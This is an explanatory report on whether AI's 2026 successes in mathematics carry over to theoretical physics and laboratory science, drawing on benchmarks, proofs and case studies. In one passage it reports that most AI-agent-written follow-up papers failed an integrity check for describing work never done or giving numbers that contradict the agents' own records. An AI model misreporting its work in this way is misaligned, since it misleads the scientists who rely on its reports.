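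The best-known early success came in 2021, when Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians who study knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. The mathematicians suspected that the geometry of a knot was related to its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra, but they didn't know how. The team trained a neural network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. The network did far better than chance on knots it had not seen, so some relation had to exist. The team then found that three of the measurements affected the predictions clearly more than the others.

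The mathematicians combined those three into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured that for every knot *K* of the kind they were studying,

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ × vol(*K*) + *c*₂

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. Several large collections of knots agreed with this. The mathematicians then constructed special knots that broke it, added another geometric measurement to the formula, and proved the new version. People therefore posed the question, invented the concept, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. The network confirmed that there was something to find and narrowed the search, which was a real contribution but a small part of the research.

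Burtsev and colleagues describe another case, in which nobody had posed the question beforehand. In 2022, researchers using AI to analyse elliptic curves, an important type of object in number theory, plotted their data and noticed that certain averages formed wave-like bands. They named the bands "murmurations" because they looked like flocks of starlings. This discovery too depended on people noticing something odd.

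AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, automates more of the work. The language model Gemini proposes changes to a computer program, a scoring program rates the results, and the system builds on the versions that score best. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried it on 67 mathematical problems later that year. In most cases it matched the best known solution, and in several it found a better one. Sometimes it also turned solutions for a few sizes of a problem into a formula for every size, which is close to finding a conjecture.

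But people chose all 67 problems and decided how to score the answers. In a problem about packing circles into a square, for example, the score can be the total of the circles' radii. This check is fast, reliable and graded, so AlphaEvolve had feedback at least as helpful as Lean's. Its success is good evidence that AI can find unexpected mathematical objects when a computer can rate them, but much weaker evidence that AI can decide which objects are worth looking for.

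In most of the 2026 results, people also posed the question and AI helped answer it. OpenAI's model had to find an inventive arrangement of points to refute the unit-distance conjecture, but Erdős had posed the problem in 1946. In physics, Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had noticed an unexplained mathematical relationship in the theory of jamming, which describes how loose grains lock together into a solid. Skuse (2026), in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math*, reports that they explained it a decade later with Claude's help.

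Burtsev and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no AI system had yet invented a radically new concept of the kind the deepest advances often need. Number theorists found no such concept in October's quasi-Riemann proof either.

The best evidence that AI can find conjectures is on a smaller scale. On Erdős problem 125, for example, AlphaProof Nexus came up with three lemmas itself. Lean gave indirect feedback on the choice of lemmas by checking whether they led to a finished proof. A model could learn from such feedback to propose useful intermediate claims, and a similar skill would help a scientist explain a particular puzzling result. But the feedback measures only whether a claim helps with a target that someone has already set.

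The astrophysicist Adam Frank's main objection, in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), is that humans gave the AI systems behind the 2026 results both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. He is right about the facts, but most human scientists depend on others in the same way. A doctoral student often gets a topic from a supervisor and earlier results from the library, and we still call the student's work research. AI systems that could only take on assigned problems could still do most of a field's daily work, though people would remain in charge of its direction.

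Frank also argues that science studies things such as mountains, living creatures and societies, which nobody could deduce from axioms. Scientists have to observe them before trying to explain them. This does distinguish science from mathematics, but a system with cameras and instruments can make observations too. Researchers have begun to test whether such a system would notice anything important in what it observes.

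### Concepts that change under counterexamples

The knot researchers did not throw away their conjecture when they found counterexamples. They used the counterexamples to improve it. The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Proofs and Refutations* that mathematical concepts often develop in this way. His main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces:

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

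Here *V* is the number of corners, *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4. A square picture frame with bevelled joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

One response is to say that these strange objects aren't polyhedra, which Lakatos called "monster-barring". Another is to restrict the formula to a safe class, such as solids with no dents or holes. Lakatos thought it more productive to find the step at which the proof fails. The proof he discusses removes one face and flattens the rest onto a plane, and a picture frame can't be flattened like this. Being able to be flattened then becomes a condition of the theorem and defines a new class of polyhedra. Mathematicians eventually treated *V* − *E* +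 *F* as an interesting property in its own right, because it can be used to work out how many holes go through a surface. It became a basic concept of topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend.

Lean could check each of the corrected theorems, but it could not identify which one would lead to a new branch of mathematics. Scientists face much the same choice when a measurement doesn't fit a theory. Chlorine, for example, stopped being an exception to Prout's rule only when scientists changed the concept of an element to allow for isotopes.

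This is probably the best argument that mathematics and empirical science require the same skill. But a system that proves a formal statement has little opportunity to practise that skill, because the definitions are fixed before the search begins. For example, when Erdős problem 125 needed a better definition of density, people, not AlphaProof Nexus, chose it.

### Deciding what to leave out

To model something real, a scientist has to decide which quantities to include, what to simplify and which equations to use. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, recalls the joke about a physicist who tries to help a dairy farm and begins by assuming a spherical cow. The joke illustrates how a good idealization discards almost everything about a problem and keeps the part that matters.

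One of his examples is the fractional quantum Hall effect. At very low temperatures and in a strong magnetic field, the electrical conductance across a thin layer of electrons can stay at exactly one third of a natural unit, even when the field changes slightly. To explain this directly, physicists would have had to calculate how a vast number of electrons affect one another, which no computer could do. In 1983 Robert Laughlin instead guessed the electrons' wavefunction, the mathematical expression that gives the probability of finding them in any arrangement. Apart from a constant factor, it is

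ψ = ∏ᵢ﹤ⱼ (*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)^*m* × exp(−Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|² / 4ℓ²)

The complex number *z*ᵢ gives the position of electron *i* in the layer, and ℓ is a length that depends on the magnetic field. The symbol ∏ means a product with one factor for each pair of electrons. Quantum mechanics requires ψ to change sign when two electrons swap places, so *m* must be odd.

The probability of an arrangement is proportional to |ψ|², so when two electrons are a small distance *r* apart, it is proportional to *r*^(2*m*). Halving that distance makes the arrangement 4 times less likely if *m* = 1, and 64 times less likely if *m* = 3, the value that describes the one-third state. The electrons therefore stay well apart, as one would expect of particles that repel each other. The formula leaves out the atoms of the material, its impurities and even the strength of the repulsion.

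Laughlin did not derive this formula from the basic equations, so a proof assistant would have had no proof to check. Support came from exact calculations with a few electrons, which agreed closely with his guess, and later from experiments. Laughlin had predicted disturbances that behave like particles with a third of an electron's charge, and physicists measured that charge in 1997.

An AI system could in principle have tried thousands of formulas against the exact calculations, much as AlphaEvolve tries thousands of programs. This part of modelling resembles the mathematics that AI is already good at. But somebody first had to realise that one simple formula might describe the whole layer, and that a few electrons would be enough to test it.

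### Rediscovering the laws of physics

A model can make excellent predictions without learning the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the paths of planets, and it became very good at predicting where they would go next. They then trained it a little more to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the planet's distance from the Sun. The network predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense.

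A network can predict a planet's path without learning the force behind it, because the planet follows almost the same ellipse on each orbit and the network can continue the curve. Kepler described the ellipses accurately decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates what a network needs in order to learn the force as well. It notes that the earlier failure to learn the force persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data, so more data of the same kind may not be enough.

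These networks had learned only from orbits, but a leading language model's training data includes Newton's law many times, so the model could simply recall it. To prevent this, *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) turns 12 real laws of physics into 108 invented ones, for example by changing an exponent or replacing an addition with a multiplication. Each invented law appears in three settings (alone, in a simple system and in a complex system), which makes 324 tasks. The model chooses the inputs for each experiment, such as two masses and the distance between them, and receives the results. An answer is correct if the formula has the right structure, even if the constants are wrong.

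GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, found the right formula 75.9% of the time. It found 90.3% of the easiest laws when they appeared alone, but only 40.3% of the hardest ones in complex systems. These results are from 2025, and later models may well do better.

When Zheng and colleagues added random measurement errors at a level of just 0.0001 to the results, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 12–16%. Its formulas still predicted the data about as well as before, but more of them had the wrong structure. Several different formulas can fit even slightly noisy data, which is a mild case of underdetermination.

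*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to work out which quantities matter, whereas NewtonBench supplies them. It contains 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as hidden particles, an extra dimension or a force that changes over time. The model places test particles in a world, observes their motion, and then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. It passes only if both are good enough.

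Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions but passed only 21.7% on a single attempt. With more rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on a type of law early and then adjusted the numbers. Claude started out behind, but its explanations kept improving. This difference resembles the one between Kepler and Newton, and a score based only on prediction would have hidden it.

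Both models did better when they chose their own experiments than when a computer placed the particles at random. The openly available models did about as well either way. So some general models have already learned to choose useful experiments. Developers could also train models to do this, since a simulator can score each attempt automatically, but Wiemann and colleagues caution that improvement in their simulated worlds might not carry over to real science.

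Another common failure is to keep a hypothesis after the evidence contradicts it. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 243 attempts at NewtonBench by a small Gemini model. In 15.7% of them, the model recognised that its results conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. The researchers then gave the model a system that records every hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and the questions still open. The share fell to 9.5%, and the model found the right law in 60.9% of tasks, up from 46.6%. Lean makes this failure much rarer in mathematics, but in an experiment the model has to judge when a conflict is serious.

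In all these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that hint. They put 12 models in simulated rooms containing balls and boxes and invited them to explore. Fourteen of the 15 rooms had one altered physical law. To succeed, a model had to identify the altered law and support everything in its report with experiments.

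GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its attempts in the altered rooms, and the other 11 models never succeeded. In one room, an invisible force drove a red ball north but paused for a while whenever the model pushed something. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start to move unexpectedly, postponed its planned test and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement and carried on with its plan.

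The zeros make the other models look worse than they were. Claude Opus 5 identified the correct law in 16.7% of its attempts, but the judge rejected all of those reports for claiming more than the experiments supported. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured GPT-6 Astra. Still, false discoveries were a problem. In the one room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports for claiming that a law had changed or for explaining normal behaviour without enough evidence.

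| Test | What the model knows at the start | Best model | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | There is a law to find, and which quantities matter | GPT-5 | 75.9% |
| DiscoverPhysics | There is a law to find | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% |
| Free exploration | Only that it may explore | GPT-6 Astra | 16.7% |

The success rate falls as the tests provide less information, even though the best model in each row is newer than the one above. The tests also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that the missing information causes the decline. Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by telling GPT-6 Astra that laws might have changed and giving it a clue about each room. Its success rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. These percentages imply 7 and 12 successes in 42 attempts, so chance could explain part of the difference. Allowing it five times as many turns did not help,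 because it usually stopped after about 40 turns.

### Where proof enters the cycle of research

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes the work of an AI scientist as a repeated cycle:

1. Propose a hypothesis.
2. Deduce what it predicts.
3. Design and carry out an experiment.
4. Interpret the results.
5. Revise the hypothesis, and start again.

Proof belongs in step 2, although mathematics also helps with experimental design and statistics. A pendulum is a simple example of how far proof can go.

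Suppose that a small weight hangs from a light rod of length *L*, and that we ignore friction and air resistance. This is already an idealization. The school formula for the period, the time of one complete swing, is

*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. According to this formula, a wide swing takes exactly as long as a narrow one. But its derivation replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which is accurate only for small angles. Without that shortcut, the period is

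*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*) × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …)

where θ is the largest angle the pendulum reaches, in radians. Lean could check both derivations and would accept both, because each formula really does follow from its own assumptions. Only an experiment can determine which describes a real pendulum better.

Not every experiment is suitable. Suppose we know *L* and *g* precisely, the pendulum is 1 metre long, and our timing is typically off by 1%, or about 0.02 seconds.

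| Largest angle | School formula | Fuller formula | Difference | Difference compared with timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.006 s | 2.010 s | 0.2% | 0.2 times |
| 60° | 2.006 s | 2.153 s | 7.3% | 7 times |

At 10°, the timing error hides the difference. Even if the measured period exactly matched the fuller formula, the likelihood ratio in its favour would be only about 1.02, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. At 60°, the ratio would be several hundred billion. That figure is too extreme for real stopwatch measurements, since people sometimes make large mistakes, but a single wide swing would still convince almost anyone. Separating the two formulas equally well at 10° would take about 1,500 measurements, so a researcher who chose the narrow swing could work carefully for days and learn less than another would learn from a wide swing in a few seconds.

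Once both formulas are written down, choosing the wide swing is a mathematical problem of finding the angle at which the predictions differ most relative to the error. An AI system that is good at mathematics should be good at this too. Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, already chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, according to King.

GPT-6 Astra made a similar choice in one of the simulated rooms. A red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. They could have been exchanging colours, or each could have been switching between red and blue at every collision, whatever the other ball's colour. GPT-6 Astra tested this by making two red balls collide, because more collisions between a red ball and a blue one would have looked the same under either explanation. Both balls stayed red, so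 it could rule out the second.

Thinking of the rival hypothesis in the first place is harder. Someone who knew only the school formula would have no reason to try a wide swing. In one failed attempt in *DiscoverPhysics*, the force changed over time, but the model had not measured at enough different times to detect the change. GPT-5.5 failed in those worlds mostly because it did not consider the right kind of law. King regards the problem of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify as still unsolved, and traces it back to programs of the 1970s and 1980s that tried to generate new concepts.

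## How well do AI systems do theoretical physics?

Theoretical physics is the nearest test of whether AI's success in mathematics carries over to empirical science. Much of the daily work is mathematical and none of it needs a laboratory, so AI systems avoid most of the practical obstacles they would meet in biology. But a theory of physics, however elegant, is wrong if it doesn't match the real world. If the mathematical results of 2026 predict anything about empirical science, the effect should appear early in theoretical physics.

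By December 2026, AI systems could do almost any well-defined calculation that physicists gave them, but they had not yet led a major discovery in physics.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

In spring 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, so he and his colleagues decided to build a proper test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the 50 problems they collected, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes.

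The team asked experts for current research problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors used results from their own notes. More often, contributors altered a calculation from a recent paper, for example by changing the number of dimensions, so that the same method gave a different answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The collection contains no important open problems, because the team advised contributors to publish solutions to those instead.

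A program graded only the final answers. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so the team asked for numbers wherever possible. One problem originally asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, hypothetical low-mass particles, turn into light inside a solid. The team added specific values and asked for the rate at two axion masses, equivalent to energies of 25 and 15 electronvolts. The solid can absorb energy only in units of 16.6 electronvolts, so a slow axion with the lower mass has too little energy and its rate should be zero. A model could easily miss this if it put the numbers into a formula without checking whether the axion had enough energy.

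Each AI system worked without hints and could write and run its own programs. The team tested each one with and without web search.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Average cost with search, at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
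| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Web search made little difference, even though many problems need detailed formulas from earlier papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They ran each test only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. But GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to attribute to chance, because a model that solved 90% of such problems on average would get 49 or more out of 50 only about 3% of the time.

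Scores rose quickly. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems when Raju presented preliminary results at a talk in September. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%. The researchers then showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The experts checked, found subtle errors in their own work and corrected them, which brought the score to 49.

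The last part of the rise therefore came from corrections to the answer key, not improvements in the model. The result is still impressive, because the model had correctly solved problems that the specialists who wrote them got wrong. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now has GPT-6 Astra check one of his old papers each day, and it finds something to criticise in nearly all of them. Some of these criticisms may not be real errors, since a model asked to find faults will usually produce some.

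No model solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. The intended answer involves some wordplay, so failing the problem doesn't count heavily against the models. But Chandra and colleagues kept it because it resembles a real research situation, in which a physicist has slightly imprecise data and must work out what produced them. The other 49 problems mostly ask for the consequences of a known theory, which is easier.

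### Why older tests gave low scores

Until the autumn, much lower scores on other physics tests looked like good evidence that ability in mathematics did not carry over to physics. For example, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of only 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. Of 308 such answers, the physicists attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to faulty grading and 19 to mistakes by the model. In one case, the grader rejected a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had √6*P*/18, which is the same number. Another question did not specify which of two conventions to use, and the two gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

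The physicists repaired or removed the faulty questions, and the team tested the models again.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
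| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Some of these increases should be interpreted cautiously. For the first four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed faulty questions where its answer happened to match a wrong answer key. On HLE-Physics they removed 86 questions. Removing 86 questions that a model always fails would alone raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%, so the new score depends heavily on their judgement that those questions were faulty.

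The CritPt result is more convincing because the physicists checked 56 of its 70 problems regardless of how the model had done. They did not have the official answers, so they derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on these 56 problems before any were reworded. The old scores were therefore poor evidence of a gap between mathematics and physics, at least for questions with a definite answer.

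The model's remaining mistakes were often ones where it lost track of the question. In one problem it correctly found three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. In others it applied a correct result where its conditions did not hold. For example, it used an argument about a centre of mass at a single instant for fragments that could land at different times.

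### Open problems in physics

Ansari and colleagues also gave several open problems in theoretical physics to AI agents of a kind that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. This tests the inference from mathematics to physics more directly than any benchmark does, but several problems are too few to measure the size of the gap.

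AI systems also did poorly on a newer test. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) collected unpublished ideas from scientists at US national laboratories for follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers, and none of the 135 met all the scientists' conditions. That is a strict standard, since a good paper could fail on one point. More worryingly, 114 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

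One reason for the gap may be that better tools help with only part of the job. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing and extending theoretical physics, compares models with and without computational tools. The tools greatly reduced calculation errors but left conceptual errors at about the same level.

Chandra and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why models that calculate so well have not led a breakthrough. A physicist first has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler problem that is still interesting, and current agents are bad at this. When asked to suggest problems, they also tend to concentrate on details that people find dull. These are impressions from the team's experience, which it did not try to measure.

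Physicists can supply ideas that the models lack. Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist in California and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, had an idea for defining the Standard Model on a lattice. The Standard Model is the theory of the known particles and three of the four forces, and a lattice is a grid of points that replaces continuous space and time. Existing methods usually treat the forces as a series of small corrections, which fails for quantities such as the mass of the proton. Craig could not show that his idea covered every necessary case. 智东西's *困扰物理学界50多年的难题，科学家靠GPT-6 Astra给出新方案* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra helped him turn it into a definite proposal and took the lead in the proof. Other physicists still have to examine this candidate definition, but the division of labour, with the idea coming from the physicist and the mathematics from the model, matches the test results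 well.

### What Lean can check in physics

AI systems get little reliable feedback in theoretical physics, according to Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a project to build an AI agent for the subject. Theorists usually have no experiment to check their work against at first, and too little physics has so far been written in a formal language for Lean to check most of it instead.

Physicists are trying to change this with Physlib, a library that plays the same role for physics as Mathlib does for mathematics. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, explain the method with a simple example:

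1. Define a particle as an object with a mass *m*, a velocity *v* and a proof that *m* is greater than 0.
2. Define its kinetic energy as ½*mv*².
3. State the theorem that the kinetic energy is never negative.
4. Prove it. The mass is positive and the square of a real number can't be negative, so the product can't be negative either.

Lean can check every step of this proof, but, as with the two pendulum formulas, it can't check whether real objects behave that way. It would also accept the theorem for a particle moving at half the speed of light, where ½*mv*² is about 19% lower than the kinetic energy given by special relativity.

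In both mathematics and physics, people have to check that a formal statement means what its author intended. In physics, they must then also check whether its assumptions are true of nature.

Physicists can make the assumptions easier to inspect by writing them as conditions of a theorem, in the form "if these equations hold, this follows". They could instead add the assumptions to Lean as axioms, but this is riskier, because Lean could prove anything if two axioms contradicted each other. They can also test a definition by proving that it gives the right result in familiar special cases, though a wrong definition may still pass.

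Formalization is useful even with these limits. It revealed that a condition in a widely cited 2006 paper on the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, did not cover some edge cases. AI is making formalization much less work. But Krippendorf and colleagues find that models are better at proving statements than at choosing definitions, and Lean can check only the proofs.

### The Yang–Mills proof

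OpenAI's largest result in physics so far depended on this difference between a valid proof and the right definitions. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a kind of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but physicists obtain them through approximations and computer simulations, and nobody had proved that an exact, consistent version of the theory existed.

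In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four-dimensional spacetime. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The second half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero, even though the equations begin with massless particles.

Before the proof was published, OpenAI gave the material to five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, to check and explain. They released the Lean code on 10 November but held back the 1,147-page written proof. Many people objected to the delay, and on 25 November the group released everything it had.

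In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that they had wanted time because a computer can check whether the proof is valid, but not "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The group devised stronger tests, and the construction passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

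*数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a feature from the Chinese popular-science outlet 返朴, reports that critics still dispute the result's importance. They argue that the official description of the Millennium problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof, so OpenAI exaggerated when it spoke of solving half the problem. The group also acknowledged that it had used AI to digest the Lean code and did not fully understand the proof.

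Physicists were less excited than mathematicians for another reason. Particle accelerators had shown decades ago that the theory works. According to *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), researchers who apply the theory to the real world already have well-tested approximations, and an exact foundation would matter mainly in some controversial case where those approximations might mislead.

The Yang–Mills result is weak evidence that AI can do empirical science, because the theory was 70 years old, the goal was fairly well defined, and mathematicians had sketched a possible route in the 1980s. The result does show that AI can repair the mathematical foundations of physics, which few people expected to happen soon.

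### Quantum gravity

Accelerator experiments have not shown how gravity works at the smallest scales. General relativity describes gravity, and quantum mechanics describes the other forces. Each has passed every test so far, but they conflict when physicists try to combine them. A theory of quantum gravity would resolve the conflict. String theory, the most popular candidate, allows roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes.

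AI has made progress on related problems that have a checkable answer. On 17 November, Anthropic announced that Claude had solved two of them. One concerned a change that Stephen Hawking and Don Page discovered in 1983, in which a theoretical universe full of hot gas turns into one containing a black hole. Physicists can study this change through an equivalent theory without gravity. In 2003 they set out the calculation needed to show whether the change in that theory is sudden or gradual, but it was so laborious that nobody finished it. Several copies of Claude did each step independently, compared their results and found that the change is sudden. The second problem was to find the highest possible mass for the lightest black hole in a simplified universe with two dimensions of space. Claude solved it with a method from the study of sphere packing, and Lean checked the result. Anthropic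 acknowledges that neither problem directly describes our universe.

A full theory is much harder to judge. To observe quantum effects of gravity directly, physicists would need an accelerator about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful today. With the same magnets, a circular accelerator's radius grows in proportion to its energy, so the collider's radius of about 4.3 kilometres would have to grow to about 450 light years.

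A weaker accelerator could in principle detect small traces of the same effects, but they would be extremely small. A typical estimate of their relative size is

(*E* / *E*ₚ)²

where *E* is the energy of the collision and *E*ₚ is the Planck energy, at which quantum effects of gravity become strong. For the Large Hadron Collider, this is about 10⁻³⁰. To detect a relative difference of that size in how often something happens, physicists would need around 10⁶⁰ collisions, and the collider produces roughly 10¹⁶ a year. If two theories differ only by this much, the likelihood ratio from any realistic experiment is almost exactly 1, so the result would give no reason to prefer either. Physicists have proposed indirect tests, but so far none has produced a decisive result.

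In an 83-page paper from 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, proposed a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. He developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over a few months, using about 400 million tokens. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that physicists soon disagreed over whether the paper works. Critics said that it assumed or postponed the hardest steps, such as showing that the theory reduces to general relativity at large scales.

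Specialists can settle that argument by examining the mathematics, perhaps with help from Lean. But suppose the paper passes, and AI systems then produce 20 more theories that are equally consistent and agree with everything physicists have measured. At most one of them could correctly describe our universe, unless some are the same theory in different mathematical language. More reasoning might eliminate a few by finding hidden contradictions. Choosing among the rest would require a new observation, which faster theorizing would not provide.

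Human physicists have had the same problem for decades, so it doesn't show that AI is worse than they are. But it means AI could match or surpass the best theorists and still not settle the question they most want to answer.

### What physicists expect

The physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed all said AI was beginning to transform their field. Juan Maldacena, a leading physicist, uses AI to search the literature and do calculations, and thinks it increasingly helps with calculations that used to be too long. Edward Witten, the most cited living theorist, has credited Claude in recent papers. Karch keeps AI agents running around the clock, though OpenAI gives him an expensive ChatGPT subscription for free.

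AI's effect is visible in the number of papers. From January to October 2026, arXiv received about 30% more papers on high-energy theory than in the same months of 2025. Annual growth had never exceeded 8% in the previous 20 years. Many of the new papers are rough, and nobody has time to read them all.

Opinions differ more about future progress. Kagan-Kans expects physics to develop differently from mathematics, because experiments constrain it and its biggest questions are so vague that AI may not help with them quickly. If calculation takes almost no effort, physicists may spend more time on concepts. According to 返朴, Daniel Harlow, who works on quantum gravity at MIT, says that by the time he can start a calculation, he has probably done 95% of the work. An AI that did only the remaining 5% would barely speed up his research.

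Others expect AI to take over the conceptual work too. 返朴 quotes one physicist who thinks that AI will do most of the creative steps by summer 2027 and that a year later people will no longer understand its work. Another forecast is that an AI will be the world's best theoretical physicist within five years. None of these forecasts includes a method that others could check.

返朴 also mentions a physicist's estimate that AI in physics is 6 to 12 months behind AI in mathematics, but does not name the physicist or explain the figure. The lag depends heavily on which problems are compared. For well-defined problems there is hardly any, since GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 in physics in the same month as the best First Proof score, nine out of ten. For famous open problems, AI began to succeed in mathematics around the middle of May 2026, so the estimate implies a comparable result in physics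 between November 2026 and May 2027. Physicists had not seen one by early December, but most of that period remained. For quantum gravity, an estimate in months makes little sense, because the delay depends on when someone finds a way to test the theories.

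## How well do AI systems do laboratory science?

By late 2026 AI systems had done useful work at every stage of wet-lab research, from suggesting hypotheses to operating the instruments. A wet lab is a laboratory where people or machines physically handle chemicals, cells or organisms. A theoretical physicist can finish a calculation at a desk, but a biologist with a good plan still has to grow the cells, mix the chemicals and decide whether to trust the result. In the best-documented cases of AI use in wet labs, people still chose the goal, kept the laboratory running and judged at least some of the results.

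### Proposing hypotheses

In spring 2026 Anthropic formed a biology research group, which built its own laboratory. The group's first result was a previously undescribed enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 protein families as possible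 partners for a reverse transcriptase and filed 19 reports for people to read.

An agent made the discovery on a detour, when it was reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme and noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and wrote a report. Such repeats are interesting because biologists first noticed CRISPR, the system behind modern gene editing, as an odd set of repeats in bacterial DNA. The new system has a similar array of repeats but lacks the genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby.

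Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory tests and found that the virus's host makes a set of distinct short RNAs from the array. When Anthropic announced the discovery in September, the scientists had not yet shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on those RNAs, and they did not know what the system was for.

The agent did better here than most models did in the simulated rooms with altered physics, where they tended to continue with their plans when something odd happened. But noticing one odd pattern in 949 sessions doesn't show how many others the agents overlooked. DNA sequences are also a form of text, which language models are well suited to handle. The agent needed only a database to find the system, but establishing its function requires experiments.

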